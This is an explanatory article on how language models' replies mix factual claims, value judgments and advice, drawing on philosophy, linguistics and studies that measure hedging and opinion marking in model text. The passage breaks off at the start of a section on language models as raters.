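# How language models mark the difference between opinion and fact

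## What separates a value judgment, a piece of advice and a factual claim?

A single answer from a language model (a computer program that writes text) often mixes factual claims about the world with value judgments about what is good or bad and advice about what to do. Writers can mark the difference with phrases such as "in my view" or "according to the survey", but English doesn't require them, so readers can't always tell from the wording which kind of claim they are reading.

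Developers build these models in two broad stages. They first train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, then tune it on ratings of its replies from people or automated graders. The training text includes encyclopedia entries, film reviews, court rulings and forum arguments, and the prediction task is the same for all of them. Neither stage requires anyone to label sentences as fact or judgment. A model may or may not learn to mark the difference from how people write and what raters reward.

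Suppose someone asks a model, "Is it wrong to read my partner's messages?" Here is an invented reply, with a label after each sentence:

1. "About a third of American adults with partners have gone through a partner's phone in secret." (factual claim)
2. "Reading someone's private messages without asking is wrong." (value judgment)
3. "You should tell your partner what is worrying you instead." (advice)
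4. "Going through the phone while they sleep is sneaky." (a sentence that turns on a thick term)
5. "Seven in ten Americans think it is rarely or never acceptable to look." (attributed opinion)

The reply is made up, but its figures are real. *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age* (Pew Research Center, 2020) reports that 34% of adults with partners said in an October 2019 survey that they had looked through their partner's phone without the partner knowing. Pew asked all 4,860 adults in the sample whether this was acceptable, and 42% answered "never", 28% "rarely", 21% "sometimes" and 8% "always". The reply's opening sentence is slightly stronger than this evidence, since Pew could count only the people who admitted to looking.

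### The terms

A factual claim is a statement, true or false, about how things are, which evidence could in principle confirm or refute. A value judgment is an evaluation of something, for example as good, wrong, beautiful or fair. Advice is an instruction or recommendation about what to do. Value judgments and statements of what ought to be done, including advice, are called normative statements. A thick term is a word that both describes and evaluates. For example, calling an act "sneaky" describes it as stealthy and also criticizes it.

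Attribution means naming the person or body whose view a writer is reporting. The sentence about seven in ten Americans reports an opinion, but it is a factual claim because a better survey could show that the number is wrong. In *Fact and Opinion*, Hutchins and Kelley (2023) make the same point about taste, that it is a fact that a chocolate-loving friend likes chocolate. Without the words "Seven in ten Americans think", the sentence in the reply would be a bare value judgment.

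The other terms are about wording. Stance marking is wording that shows a writer's attitude to a claim, how sure the writer is of it, or whose view it is. A hedge ("perhaps", "seems") lowers the writer's commitment to a claim, and a booster ("clearly", "certainly") raises it. Self-mention is a writer's reference to themselves, as in "I think". Verbs like "must" can be deontic modals, which express what someone requires or recommends ("you must apologise"), or epistemic modals, which express what is possible or likely given what is known ("she must be asleep by now"). A flat statement is a plain "X is Y" sentence with no hedge, self-mention or named source. "Reading someone's private messages without asking is wrong" and "Paris is the capital of France" are both flat statements, so grammar alone does not separate the value judgment from the factual claim.

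### Could evidence settle it?

Most people who try to sort facts from opinions use some version of this question. Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* is based on it. In that 2018 survey, 5,035 American adults classified news statements as factual or opinion. A statement was factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, and an opinion if it rested on the values and beliefs of whoever made it. The statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States counted as factual, and "Democracy is the greatest form of government" counted as an opinion. The test works for cases like these, and for the invented reply's phone statistic and its "is wrong" sentence.

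A factual claim can be false. People often use "fact" to mean "truth", and some school worksheets teach it that way, which leaves no place for false factual claims. Hutchins and Kelley give the example "The city of Weslaco is in Starr County". It is false, but a reader who has never heard of either place can still see that it is a factual statement. If a model wrote that two thirds of partnered Americans had gone through a partner's phone, that would also be a false factual claim. It would need to be corrected, and adding "in my view" would only make it worse.

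Advice is harder to classify because so much of it rests on facts. Suppose someone whose mole has changed shape is told, "You should see a doctor." Evidence can show how often such moles turn out to be cancer and how much early treatment helps, but those findings alone don't establish that the person should go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes a principle named after the philosopher David Hume, which says that, trivial cases aside, no valid argument reaches an evaluative conclusion unless its premises include some evaluative content, perhaps unspoken. Here the unspoken premise is that avoiding a death from cancer is worth the time a visit takes. Nearly everyone accepts that, so nobody states it, and the advice is taken for a purely medical claim.

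"You should leave him" has the same structure, but its missing premise is about how much unhappiness a marriage is worth, and people differ a great deal about that. In both cases, evidence can undermine the advice, but evidence alone can never justify it. If the mole is a smudge of ink, there is no reason to see the doctor. If the partner in the invented reply is violent, "tell your partner what is worrying you" may be dangerous advice.

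### Words that describe and judge at once

Thick terms, a label the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced in 1985, complicate the test because part of what they convey is open to evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a bad act counts as "selfish" only if the person put themselves ahead of others to some degree. A witness could testify about whether the person did so.

Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that some of these words close the gap between "is" and "ought". Her example was "rude". She held that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. Since calling an act rude condemns it, a condemnation seems to follow from a description. The usual reply applies the same argument to "lewd", a word whose values many people reject. If an act is an overt sexual display, then by the same reasoning it is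 lewd, and so bad in a way. But many people accept the description and see nothing bad in the act, and they are not contradicting themselves. Foot had already pointed out that a dried plum is a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. That shows that "lewd" may still apply to the act, but not that anyone has to accept the condemnation that usually comes with the word.

Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that the word "cruel" cannot be split into a descriptive part and an attitude. A historian can call a monarch exceptionally cruel as plain description, but a parent who calls a teacher very cruel has criticised the teacher, and cannot simply add "and a very good teacher" without explaining in what respect. The obvious candidate for the descriptive part, "causing deep suffering", does not fit. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible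 pain and were not normally being cruel, while someone who corrupts a gifted young person in order to ruin their talent may be extremely cruel and cause no obvious pain. Putnam concludes that people can use the word with any skill only if they can see things, at least in imagination, from the evaluative point of view behind it.

"Sneaky" is similar. Its descriptive part seems to be "done in secret so as not to get caught", but that description also fits planning a surprise party.

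Putnam may be right that no clean split exists, but we can still identify value judgments in particular sentences. A sentence contains one, whatever else it contains, if two people can agree on everything that happened and one can still reject the wording. They might agree that the partner was asleep, the phone was on the nightstand and nobody asked, yet disagree about "sneaky". Ordinary words can also express value judgments. One of Pew's opinion statements was that a $15 federal minimum wage is essential for the health of the American economy, and 26% of respondents called it factual. They were partly right, because economists try to measure how a minimum wage affects jobs and prices. However, "essential" and "health" add a view about which effects matter.

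### How sure, and what kind

The remaining hard cases are claims that people call opinions only because nobody can know yet whether they are true. In *The Fact/Opinion Distinction*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher John Corvino reports that people readily classify "A Democrat will win the presidency in 2016" as an opinion. The sentence turned out to be false in November 2016, though its meaning had not changed.

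Disputed facts get the same treatment, and Hutchins and Kelley give as examples the causes of the American Civil War and whether a patient has chronic fatigue syndrome. People call a diagnosis an opinion, and go to another doctor for a "second opinion", but they expect both doctors to reason from medical facts, and two conflicting diagnoses cannot both be true. Hutchins and Kelley conclude from such cases that fact and opinion differ mostly in degree. Factual statements have clearer and more decisive evidence, and more people agree on them. A statement can therefore change from an opinion to a factual statement, as they say "the Earth goes round the Sun" has done.

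This seems about right as a description of how people use the two words, but it is not much help in sorting a model's sentences, because it groups a shaky diagnosis with a heartfelt moral conviction. The definition that Corvino tries out has the same defect more obviously. It counts a statement as opinion if its content is subjective *or* if the available evidence supports it poorly, which are two different properties. Corvino ends by proposing to give up the distinction between fact and opinion. Hutchins and Kelley object that too much depends on it, including American libel law, under which only false statements of fact, not opinions, can be libellous.

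There is a way to keep what is useful in it, which is to ask two questions in place of one. How certain is the claim? And what kind of claim is it? The answers vary independently, as four sentences about the same partner and the same phone show:

| | Sure | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | "Most phones let the owner set a passcode." | "Your partner is probably texting a colleague." |
| Value judgment | "Reading the messages aloud to humiliate your partner would clearly be wrong." | "It may be wrong to read them even if your partner once gave you the passcode." |

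Someone can be unsure of a value judgment even when they know the relevant facts. They may know exactly what their partner meant by sharing a phone passcode three years ago, in a happier time, and still be unsure whether that permission is good enough today. More evidence about the phone or the partner might not remove that doubt. People tend to be suspicious of unsure value judgments because the doubt seems to be about some fact. Sometimes it is, as when someone doesn't know whether their partner meant the passcode as standing permission and could settle the question by asking.

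Under this scheme, predictions and disputed diagnoses are factual claims, though often uncertain ones. Adding a hedge or a booster doesn't change what kind of claim a sentence makes. "It is probably wrong" is still a value judgment, only a less confident one than "it is wrong". The kind of claim is easy to confuse with the speaker's confidence, partly because English uses some of the same words to mark both. "I think the shop closes at six" mainly shows doubt, whereas "I think that was cruel" may come from someone who has no doubt and wants to present the judgment as their own. A model could therefore choose its hedges and boosters carefully without showing readers which of its sentences are judgments.

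### Do value judgments state facts?

Philosophers disagree about whether a value judgment such as "is wrong" can also be true in the way that a claim about phones is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims are meant to report facts and that at least some of them do so correctly. Expressivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes for or against something, which are closer to approval or desire than to belief, according to the encyclopedia's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*. Relativists hold that a moral judgment is true or false only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Moral Relativism* (2004), "Polygamy is morally wrong" could be true in one society and false in another.

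Realism has more adherents among academic philosophers than its rivals do, but it is far from a consensus. Some realists also identify moral facts with natural ones, in which case evidence might bear on "is wrong" more directly than the usual test allows. The three camps would disagree about how a model should word a moral sentence, but they can still agree on which sentences are moral. A realist who thinks it a plain fact that reading the messages is wrong can still see that this sentence evaluates an act and that the one about a third of American adults does not.

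## Which words show that a sentence is a judgment rather than a report?

Some languages attach a marker to a sentence to show whether the speaker saw the event, worked it out or heard about it. Von Fintel (2006), in *Modality and Language*, notes that English has no elaborate system of this kind and uses words such as "apparently" instead. English has no dedicated marker for value judgments either, so writers rely on various words and constructions, most of which also have other uses.

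### "Must", "should" and "have to"

"He must be home" usually expresses a conclusion from evidence, while "he must go home" usually expresses an obligation. English could simply have two words spelled "must". But French *devoir*, Italian *dovere* and Malay *mesti* have the same double use, and so many languages are unlikely to share one accident. The linguist Angelika Kratzer therefore proposed a single meaning with two blanks, which the context fills in. Hacquard's handbook article *Modality* (2011) gives the resulting rule, here in slightly simplified notation:

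> "must *p*" is true in *w* if and only if *p* is true in every world in Best(∩*f*(*w*), *g*(*w*))

Here *p* is the sentence without "must", such as "he is home". A "world" is a complete way things could be, and *w* is the one in which someone makes the statement. The first blank, *f*, supplies the relevant facts, and ∩*f*(*w*) is the set of worlds in which all those facts hold. The second blank, *g*, supplies ideals, which may be laws, moral principles, goals or the normal course of events. One world ranks at least as high as another if it meets every ideal that the other meets, and "Best" keeps the top-ranked worlds. For "may" or "can", *p* needs to be true in at least one of these top-ranked worlds.

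A neighbour who sees a man's car outside and his lights on at midnight might say "he must be home". Those facts fill the first blank. They are compatible with worlds where he is home and with a few odd ones where a burglar has switched on the lights. The normal course of events fills the second blank, and the burglar worlds rank low by that standard. The sentence is true because he is home in all the highest-ranked worlds. It feels weaker than "he is home" because the real world could be one of the odd ones.

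For "he must go home", suppose he is at the office and his small daughter is alone with a fever. These facts leave open whether he goes or stays. What parents owe their children fills the second blank, and he goes home in every world that ranks best by that standard. "Must" has the same meaning as before, but the worlds are ranked by a different kind of ideal. The rest of the sentence helps readers guess which kind. According to von Fintel, "he has to see his doctor this afternoon", which describes an action, can't be a conclusion from evidence, whereas "he has to be in his office", which describes a state, can be either a conclusion or an obligation. "He must be home" can also be either, but it becomes an obligation if his mother adds "by ten".

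Kratzer's account of "must" needs two blanks, one for the facts and one for the rules, because people break rules. In von Fintel's example, a city bans double parking and fines offenders, and Robin has double parked. "Robin must pay a fine" seems true, yet in a world where everyone obeys the bylaws, nobody double parks and nobody pays a fine. We therefore have to consider only worlds where Robin double parked, then rank them by how well they follow the bylaws. The sentence would be false if Robin had not double parked, or if the bylaws required no fine.

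An obligation "must" can appear in a factual claim about what some rule requires, which evidence can settle. Adding a phrase that begins with "in view of" or "according to" tests for this. "According to the hospital regulations, visitors have to leave by six" is a report. So is "to get home in time, you have to take a taxi", which is about what works for a given goal. A sentence is normative if its ranking of possibilities comes from the writer's own view of what is good or right.

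The invented reply about the partner's phone contains the sentence "You should tell your partner what is worrying you instead", which could be meant in two ways, and the reply doesn't indicate which. Readers could complete it with "if you want to stay together", and studies of couples would then be directly relevant. They could also complete it with "because partners owe each other honesty", which no study of couples could establish.

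Ideals can also conflict. In a toy example of Kratzer's, the law consists of three rulings: murder is a crime, goat owners are liable for the damage their goats do, and goat owners are not liable for it. No world satisfies all three. The best worlds are of two sorts, and murder is a crime in both, but goat owners are liable in only one. So murder must be a crime, while goat owners may or may not be liable. Someone who values both honesty and avoiding a terrible quarrel faces a similar conflict when deciding whether to speak up to their partner. If neither value outranks the other, it is true that they may speak up but false that they must. A reply that uses "must" therefore relies on an unstated ranking of the two values.

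"Should" is weaker than "must". Von Fintel points out that "I should go to confession, but I'm not going to" is fine, while the same sentence with "must" sounds wrong. Advice doesn't need either verb. "You might try talking to him" is a suggestion, though "might" normally expresses a possibility. "Your partner is the person to talk to" means roughly that you ought to talk to your partner.

### Matters of taste and the "find" test

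Adjectives raise a different problem. Lasersohn (2005) introduces it in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* with the examples "roller coasters are fun" and "this chili is tasty". He calls "fun" and "tasty" predicates of personal taste, and avoids the word "opinion" because people also have opinions about facts. For example, someone who tastes the chili and concludes that it contains pork is giving an opinion about a fact, which the cook can check.

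If John calls the chili tasty and Mary says it isn't, they seem to disagree without either being wrong. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines this as a case where one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He then gives a short argument that it can't happen. If the chili is tasty, Mary believes something untrue, and if it isn't, John does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

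Realists about taste accept this argument, though some add that the person who is wrong may have reasoned well. Another option is to say that "tasty" means "tasty to me", in which case John and Mary aren't really disagreeing. Lasersohn objects that people talk as though they are disagreeing. If John says "I'm a doctor", Mary can't sensibly reply "No, I'm not a doctor", but she can reply "No, it isn't tasty" if he calls something tasty. Lasersohn proposes that John affirms and Mary denies the same thing, and that its truth depends on whose taste it is judged by. Kölbel also defends a relativist view.

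If Lasersohn's objection is right, adding "to me" to "the chili is tasty" turns a judgment about the chili into a factual claim about the speaker. A model that adds "to me" to label a judgment therefore also changes what it is claiming.

Faultless disagreement is a good sign of taste, but a doubtful one for morality. People can disagree about roller coasters without thinking anyone is mistaken, but people who disagree about reading a partner's messages usually think the other side is wrong. The verb "find" identifies both kinds of evaluation, since "I find it cruel" is natural and "I find it rectangular" is odd. *The presumption of Realism*, a paper on what ordinary moral language assumes, contrasts "find" with "tasty", which sounds fine for a dish, and "find" with "vegetarian", which does not. Moral words also fit after "find", as in "Karl finds the EU's new immigration laws cruel." The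 judgments in the invented reply fit too, since someone can find it wrong or sneaky to read the messages.

The test has limits. "I found the door locked" sounds natural even though it reports a fact, because "find" there means "discover". The test also works best on adjectives, so it is little help with "you should leave him". Adding "in my opinion" gives similar results, since "in my opinion, Lionel Messi is 170 cm tall" sounds strange. But the phrase also sounds natural with experts' views on disputed facts, such as whether King Arthur existed.

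"Consider" fits more sentences than "find" does. *Subjective attitudes and counterstance contingency* (Kennedy and Willer, 2016) gives the example of Lee, who eats no animals except oysters. Kim can *consider* Lee vegetarian but can't *find* him vegetarian, though Kim can *find* him fascinating. Kennedy and Willer explain that people can settle by agreement whether someone who eats oysters counts as vegetarian, but not whether Lee is fascinating. Context matters too. It sounds odd to say that someone considers Burgundy part of France, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't sound odd to say that someone considers Crimea part of Russia, even though the two sentences have the same grammar.

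Moral words are harder to classify. *The presumption of Realism* reports a study by McNally and Stojanovic in which moral words appeared about three times as often with "consider" as with "find". The paper responds that English speakers mostly use "think", which covers both belief and evaluation, and that translators have to choose between the two. In film and television subtitles, Swedish translators rendered "think" with *tycka*, a verb much like "find", in 11 of 15 relevant sentences containing "immoral". French translators used *trouver*, which literally means "find", in 14 of 40, and *penser', the general word for "think", in 12. With "unethical", they used *trouver* in only 3 of 21. The numbers are small, and the French ones are fairly weak support. They suggest that many people treat a moral view as something other than a belief about a measurable fact, but they can't show whether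 moral facts exist.

Lasersohn doubts that any simple linguistic test will pick out the subjective words, and expects philosophers to have to argue case by case. The same word can even express a judgment in one sentence and report a fact in another. Glass (2024), in *The red dress is cute*, repeats an example in which "Obama won the debate" means that he performed better, while "Sharon won the debate" means that the judges of a debating championship declared her the winner. Davies (2021), in *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism*, goes further and argues that faultless disagreement doesn't depend on a special kind of predicate. The "find" test is still useful for a first sort if someone then checks what the word means in context.

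Calling something tasty also implies having tasted it, as Kennedy and Willer note in *Familiarity Inferences, Subjective Attitudes and Counterstance Contingency*. A language model that calls a restaurant's soup delicious has not tasted it, and is at best repeating diners' opinion without attributing it to them.

### Hedges, boosters and other people's views

Other words show how firmly a writer holds a claim, or whose claim it is. *Stance and engagement* (Hyland, 2005) presents a widely used scheme, based on 240 research articles, that divides stance marking into hedges, boosters, self-mention and attitude markers. Attitude markers are words such as "unfortunately" or "surprisingly" that show a writer's feelings about a claim.

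You can see what each of these words or phrases does by deleting it. Without a hedge or a booster, only the confidence of a judgment changes. If you delete "I think" from "I think it is wrong to look", the sentence is still a judgment, but it is no longer attributed to anyone. Deleting "unfortunately" from "Unfortunately, about a third of partnered adults have looked" leaves a plain factual claim, because "unfortunately" was the only evaluation in the sentence.

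In Hyland's scheme, a hedge presents information as opinion. That makes sense for research articles, where most claims are findings and writers use "may" to show colleagues that they are free to doubt a finding. In other kinds of writing, the definition is misleading, because a hedge shows doubt but not what kind of claim is in doubt.

Martin and White, in *Language of Evaluation*, ask how much room a statement leaves for people who see things differently. A bare assertion, which they call monoglossic ("single-voiced"), doesn't acknowledge any other view. The rest are heteroglossic, and either open up room for other views or close it down:

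- "Reading the messages is wrong" is a bare assertion.
- "Reading the messages may be wrong" and "many people think it is wrong" open up room.
- "Of course it is wrong" and "it is not harmless" close it down. The first takes the reader's agreement for granted, and the second brings up the opposite view only to reject it.

One test is whether a sentence's wording allows for a reader who disagrees. This identifies value judgments worded as if no one could disagree, but it doesn't separate facts from values, since "Paris is the capital of France" doesn't allow for disagreement either, and nobody minds.

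Du Bois's "stance triangle", from a chapter in *Stancetaking in Discourse* (2007), adds the other person in the conversation. A speaker taking a stance evaluates something, takes a position, and agrees or disagrees with someone else, all at once. Suppose the person asking about the messages has already read them. A model that replies "That was sneaky" evaluates what they did, expresses disapproval, and sides with the absent partner against them. A model that replies "Your partner has given you good reason to worry" sides with the person asking. To find the stance in a sentence, it helps to ask who would be pleased by it and who would object. This is especially useful in personal advice, where what looks like a description of events can favor one side in a quarrel.

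### Attribution, commands and generic sentences

Attribution is the clearest way to turn a judgment into a report. A simple test is whether someone who rejects the view could still accept the sentence, as someone who thinks looking is fine can accept the reply's survey figure. "The therapist claims that it is wrong" passes this test, but "the therapist points out that it is wrong" fails because the verb "points out" endorses the view.

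Imperatives such as "tell your partner" are the most explicit form of advice. It makes no sense to reply "that's true" or "that's false" to one, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a report. But like "you should", an imperative leaves out the reasons for the advice.

Generic sentences, such as "dogs have four legs", are harder to classify. They make a general claim without saying how many cases it covers, and they tolerate exceptions. *Binding, Genericity, and Predicates of Personal Taste* argues that words like "fun" and "tasty" naturally form generics, so "roller coasters are fun" sounds like a fact about roller coasters and doesn't mention who enjoys them. Some generics describe what is typical and others express a norm, and how people treat exceptions helps distinguish the two. A three-legged dog is still a dog, only an unusual one. But if someone says "loving partners don't read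 each other's messages" and hears about a loving partner who did, they may answer that this person wasn't really being loving. In that case, the sentence expressed a norm, and a survey of couples would not have refuted it.

### Four ways to pass an opinion off as fact

A value judgment does not need any of these devices. The reply's flat statement about reading private messages contains none of them, but the word "wrong" makes it an obvious judgment. A flat statement disguises an opinion only if its wording hides that it is a judgment, whose judgment it is, or that people dispute it. There are four common ways to do this, and small changes to the invented reply can produce each of them.

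The simplest error is dropping the attribution. Without "Seven in ten Americans think", the reply's last sentence becomes "It is rarely or never acceptable to look." The change is easy to miss because every remaining word comes from the original, and the survey result can seem to support the shortened sentence when it doesn't.

Adding a claim of objectivity or consensus can also make a judgment look like a report. "Everyone agrees that it is wrong to look" is a factual claim about opinion, and it is false: 29% of respondents in the Pew Research Center survey behind the reply's figures said that looking was sometimes or always acceptable. "It is objectively wrong to look" is harder to assess, because a moral realist could say it and mean it. But "objectively" adds no evidence, and readers may think it means that evidence exists. "Research shows that it is wrong to look" is worse, because evidence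 alone can't establish that looking is wrong.

The third way is to present a loaded description as if it were neutral. The reply's sentence "Going through the phone while they sleep is sneaky" openly states a judgment. In "About a third of partnered adults have this sneaky habit," the main claim is a statistic, so a reader who answers "that's not true" will seem to be disputing the number. The word "habit" also implies that people do this repeatedly, but Pew asked whether they had ever looked.

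According to Glass, an adjective after the verb, as in "the dress is cute", puts the evaluation up for discussion, while "the cute dress" treats it as settled. She cites an experiment by Kaiser and Wang in which participants rated "the orchestra was amazing" as more subjective than sentences with "the amazing orchestra". In a large sample of American English, Glass found "cute" after the verb in 61% of cases, against 4% for "red", and across 690 adjectives the more subjective ones appeared there more often. She argues that people tend to put an evaluation where others can challenge it. Glass also describes a study by Acton and Potts of Sarah Palin, a 2008 US vice-presidential candidate, who often used phrases such as "the leftist lamestream media". Acton and Potts suggest that critics felt manipulated by phrases that took their agreement for granted.

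The last of the four ways is to state a disputed evaluation flatly, such as in the reply's "is wrong" sentence. This is the mildest, because the word "wrong" shows that the sentence is a judgment, though the sentence doesn't mention that a substantial minority would disagree. The judgment is harder to spot when the evaluative word also has a factual use. "Checking a partner's phone is unhealthy" could mean that it makes people anxious, which a study could test, or that a good relationship doesn't involve it. "I find it unhealthy" sounds fine, so the "find" test detects an evaluation, but it can't rule out a medical claim as well. The surest way to tell is to ask what evidence would make the writer take the sentence back.

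## How is opinion marking in a model's text measured?

Researchers measure the wording of model text mainly by counting words from a fixed list, asking people to rate the text, or asking another language model to rate it. Most published measures are about confidence or political neutrality, so they only partly show whether a reader could pick out the opinions in a reply.

### Counting words

Counting words from a fixed list takes little effort, and anyone with the list can repeat the count. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, uses fixed lists for hedges, boosters, self-mention and modal verbs. Its hedge list has 57 entries, including "perhaps", "suggests", "around" and "rather". A listed word always counts, regardless of its meaning in the sentence, so "rather" counts as a hedge in "I would rather leave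 him". Hedges in quotations from other people count too.

Hedge counts are easiest to interpret when all the claims in a text are of one kind. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and two models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3) argued for particular answers to quiz questions, and the people used hedges roughly 40% more often. Quiz answers are factual claims, so the models' wording was more confident about facts. If a reply mixes facts, judgments and advice, a total count can't show which of them are hedged.

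### A confidence score for moral verdicts

To test how stable models' moral verdicts are, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, all since replaced by newer ones, judged each post: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model chose one of five verdicts (the narrator is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information) and explained it in a paragraph. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then scored the wording of the explanations:

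> net stance = (boosters − hedges) ÷ words × 100

A positive score means an explanation has more boosters than hedges. The boosters are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely". The hedges are "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" and any word that begins with "seem" or "appear". The word "appearance" therefore counts as a hedge, even in a remark about how someone looks. A marker doesn't count if a negation such as "not" comes within the three words before it. The analysis leaves out explanations shorter than 20 words.

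Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, so they read 200 random uses of these words in the explanations. In 66.5% of cases the word asserted a judgment, as in "Your reaction is reasonable", and the other 33.5% were phrases like "It's reasonable to feel upset". None of the 200 was a hedge, so they dropped all three words. Dropping them mattered because they occurred 0.16 to 0.43 times per 100 words, roughly two to five times the largest change in score the study found.

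They also left out "should", which marks obligation, and phrases such as "is justified" and "in the wrong", which state a moral verdict. These exclusions make sense for a measure of certainty, but they remove the words that best show that a sentence is a value judgment or advice.

The invented reply about reading a partner's messages shows the consequence. It has 56 words and no marker from either list, so it scores zero. Here is what happens if we change one sentence at a time:

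| Change to the reply | Boosters | Hedges | Words | Net stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| "is wrong" becomes "is clearly wrong" | 1 | 0 | 57 | +1.75 |
| "is wrong" becomes "may be wrong" | 0 | 1 | 57 | −1.75 |
| "About a third" becomes "Probably a third" | 0 | 1 | 56 | −1.79 |
| "In my view," added before the "is wrong" sentence | 0 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| "Everyone agrees that" added before the "is wrong" sentence | 0 | 0 | 59 | 0 |

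The score measures how certain the wording is, but not what kind of claim it is. A hedge on the statistic has almost the same effect on the score as a hedge on the moral verdict. "In my view" marks the verdict as an opinion and "Everyone agrees that" presents it as settled, but neither phrase changes the score. Without the 20-word minimum, "Reading someone's private messages without asking is wrong" and "Paris is the capital of France" would also both score zero.

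A longer list would help only a little. A count of self-mention would pick up "in my view", but also "I checked the survey". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva have a separate list of harsh moral words, such as "selfish", "cruel" and "rude", which could help find judgments that use thick terms. But that list also includes "wrong", which can be a moral verdict or a factual description, as in "the wrong address".

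### What changed when the dilemmas or the format changed

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite each dilemma in 11 ways. Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, changed the net stance score by between −0.025 and 0. The score fell by 0.014 to 0.046 when the narrator expressed guilt, admitted to a pattern of such behaviour or reported that friends disapproved. Edits that favoured the narrator raised it by 0.013 to 0.031. Retelling the whole story without the forum's slang changed the score most, raising it by 0.048 in the first person and 0.082 in the third.

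Even the largest of these changes is small. The explanations averaged about 90 words, so a rise of 0.082 means one more booster, or one fewer hedge, in about every 13 explanations. The prompts for both retellings asked the model to "provide a clear judgment", but the prompt for the original posts did not. That request alone could make a model sound more certain, so the result is weak evidence that a story's point of view affects how confidently models judge it.

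For changes in the answer format, the paper reports verdicts rather than stance scores. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, which the model receives separately from the user's message, changed 22.5%. Sending the post with no instructions changed 55.0%. When the models judged the same post three times in the same format, they gave inconsistent verdicts on only about 8% of posts.

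With no instructions, the models blamed the narrator in 9.2% of replies, down from 38.2%, and often gave sympathy and practical advice instead. A prompt that demands a verdict therefore produces moral judgments that many users would not otherwise see, perhaps in a different style. So a study of how models word opinions in ordinary conversation needs ordinary questions and free-form replies.

Hedges can also be a poor guide to how carefully a model has weighed a case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined the reasoning that three models wrote before answering. QwQ-32B hedged the most, at 3.91 hedges per 100 words. It also had the highest rate of settling on a verdict early (68.4% of cases) and the lowest rate of seriously testing its own reasoning (14.0%).

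### Human raters

Human raters can use context that word lists miss. A careful reader will notice the judgment in "about a third of partnered adults have this sneaky habit", and can usually tell whether "I think" expresses doubt or introduces an opinion. But their ratings depend on what researchers ask them to look for. In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, evaluators queried eight chatbots in 2025 and scored paragraphs from the responses from 1 to 5 for neutrality. The top score was for text that avoids "normative, partisan, or advocacy language". "In my view, this law is unjust" should score low on that scale, even though it is clearly labeled as an opinion. The scale measures how much opinion a paragraph contains, whereas opinion marking is about how clearly the paragraph labels it. Studies of news answers often use journalists as raters, and they raise the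 same question of whether the ratings measure the amount of opinion or its labeling.

Raters also disagree with each other. Two people will agree on some items by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

> κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agreed. *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

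Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used kappa to check how well people could sort the free-form replies into the five verdicts. Two raters agreed on 66.1% of replies, with a kappa of 0.57, which implies a chance agreement of about 21%. They disagreed mostly about neighbouring verdicts, such as whether a reply blamed only the narrator or everyone. When the verdicts were reduced to "blames the narrator" and "doesn't", agreement rose to 88.7% and kappa to 0.76. Chance agreement was also much higher, at about 53%, because there were only two labels. So people agreed fairly well on whom a reply blamed, but the study did not test whether they would agree on which sentences a reply marks as opinion.

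Kappa can be misleading when nearly every item has the same label. Two reviewers checked whether 100 of the rewritten dilemmas had changed in the intended way. One answered yes for all 100 and the other for 98. They agreed 98% of the time, but chance agreement was also 98%, so kappa was zero. A test of opinion marking could easily have this problem. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, labelled 678 claims from answers by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and found only 16 opinions, partly because they had picked answers full of facts. A rater who called every claim factual would agree with their labels more than 97% of the time and have a kappa of zero. A good test therefore needs plenty of opinions as well as facts.

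Even with a better mix, labelling sentences by kind is hard. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, asked 24 linguistics students to label each sentence in a set of TED talks as evaluative or non-evaluative. A sentence was evaluative if it expressed an emotion, a judgment of people's conduct or character, or an assessment of a thing, and non-evaluative if it was purely factual or neutral. The students' agreement was only 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle more than two raters, and 0.19 for the label covering people's conduct and character. For example, one student took the sentence "We have knowledge" as a plain statement of fact, while another student and an expert thought it expressed praise.

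Some of this disagreement was avoidable. None of the students were native speakers of English, and they didn't meet to settle their differences after labelling. The guidelines also didn't specify whether to label evaluations that a sentence only implies. But native speakers would probably disagree about "We have knowledge" as well.

### Language models as raters

A model used as a rater, often called a judge, can read thousands of replies and take context into account. Its prompt determines what it looks for, and in published prompts this is usually certainty:

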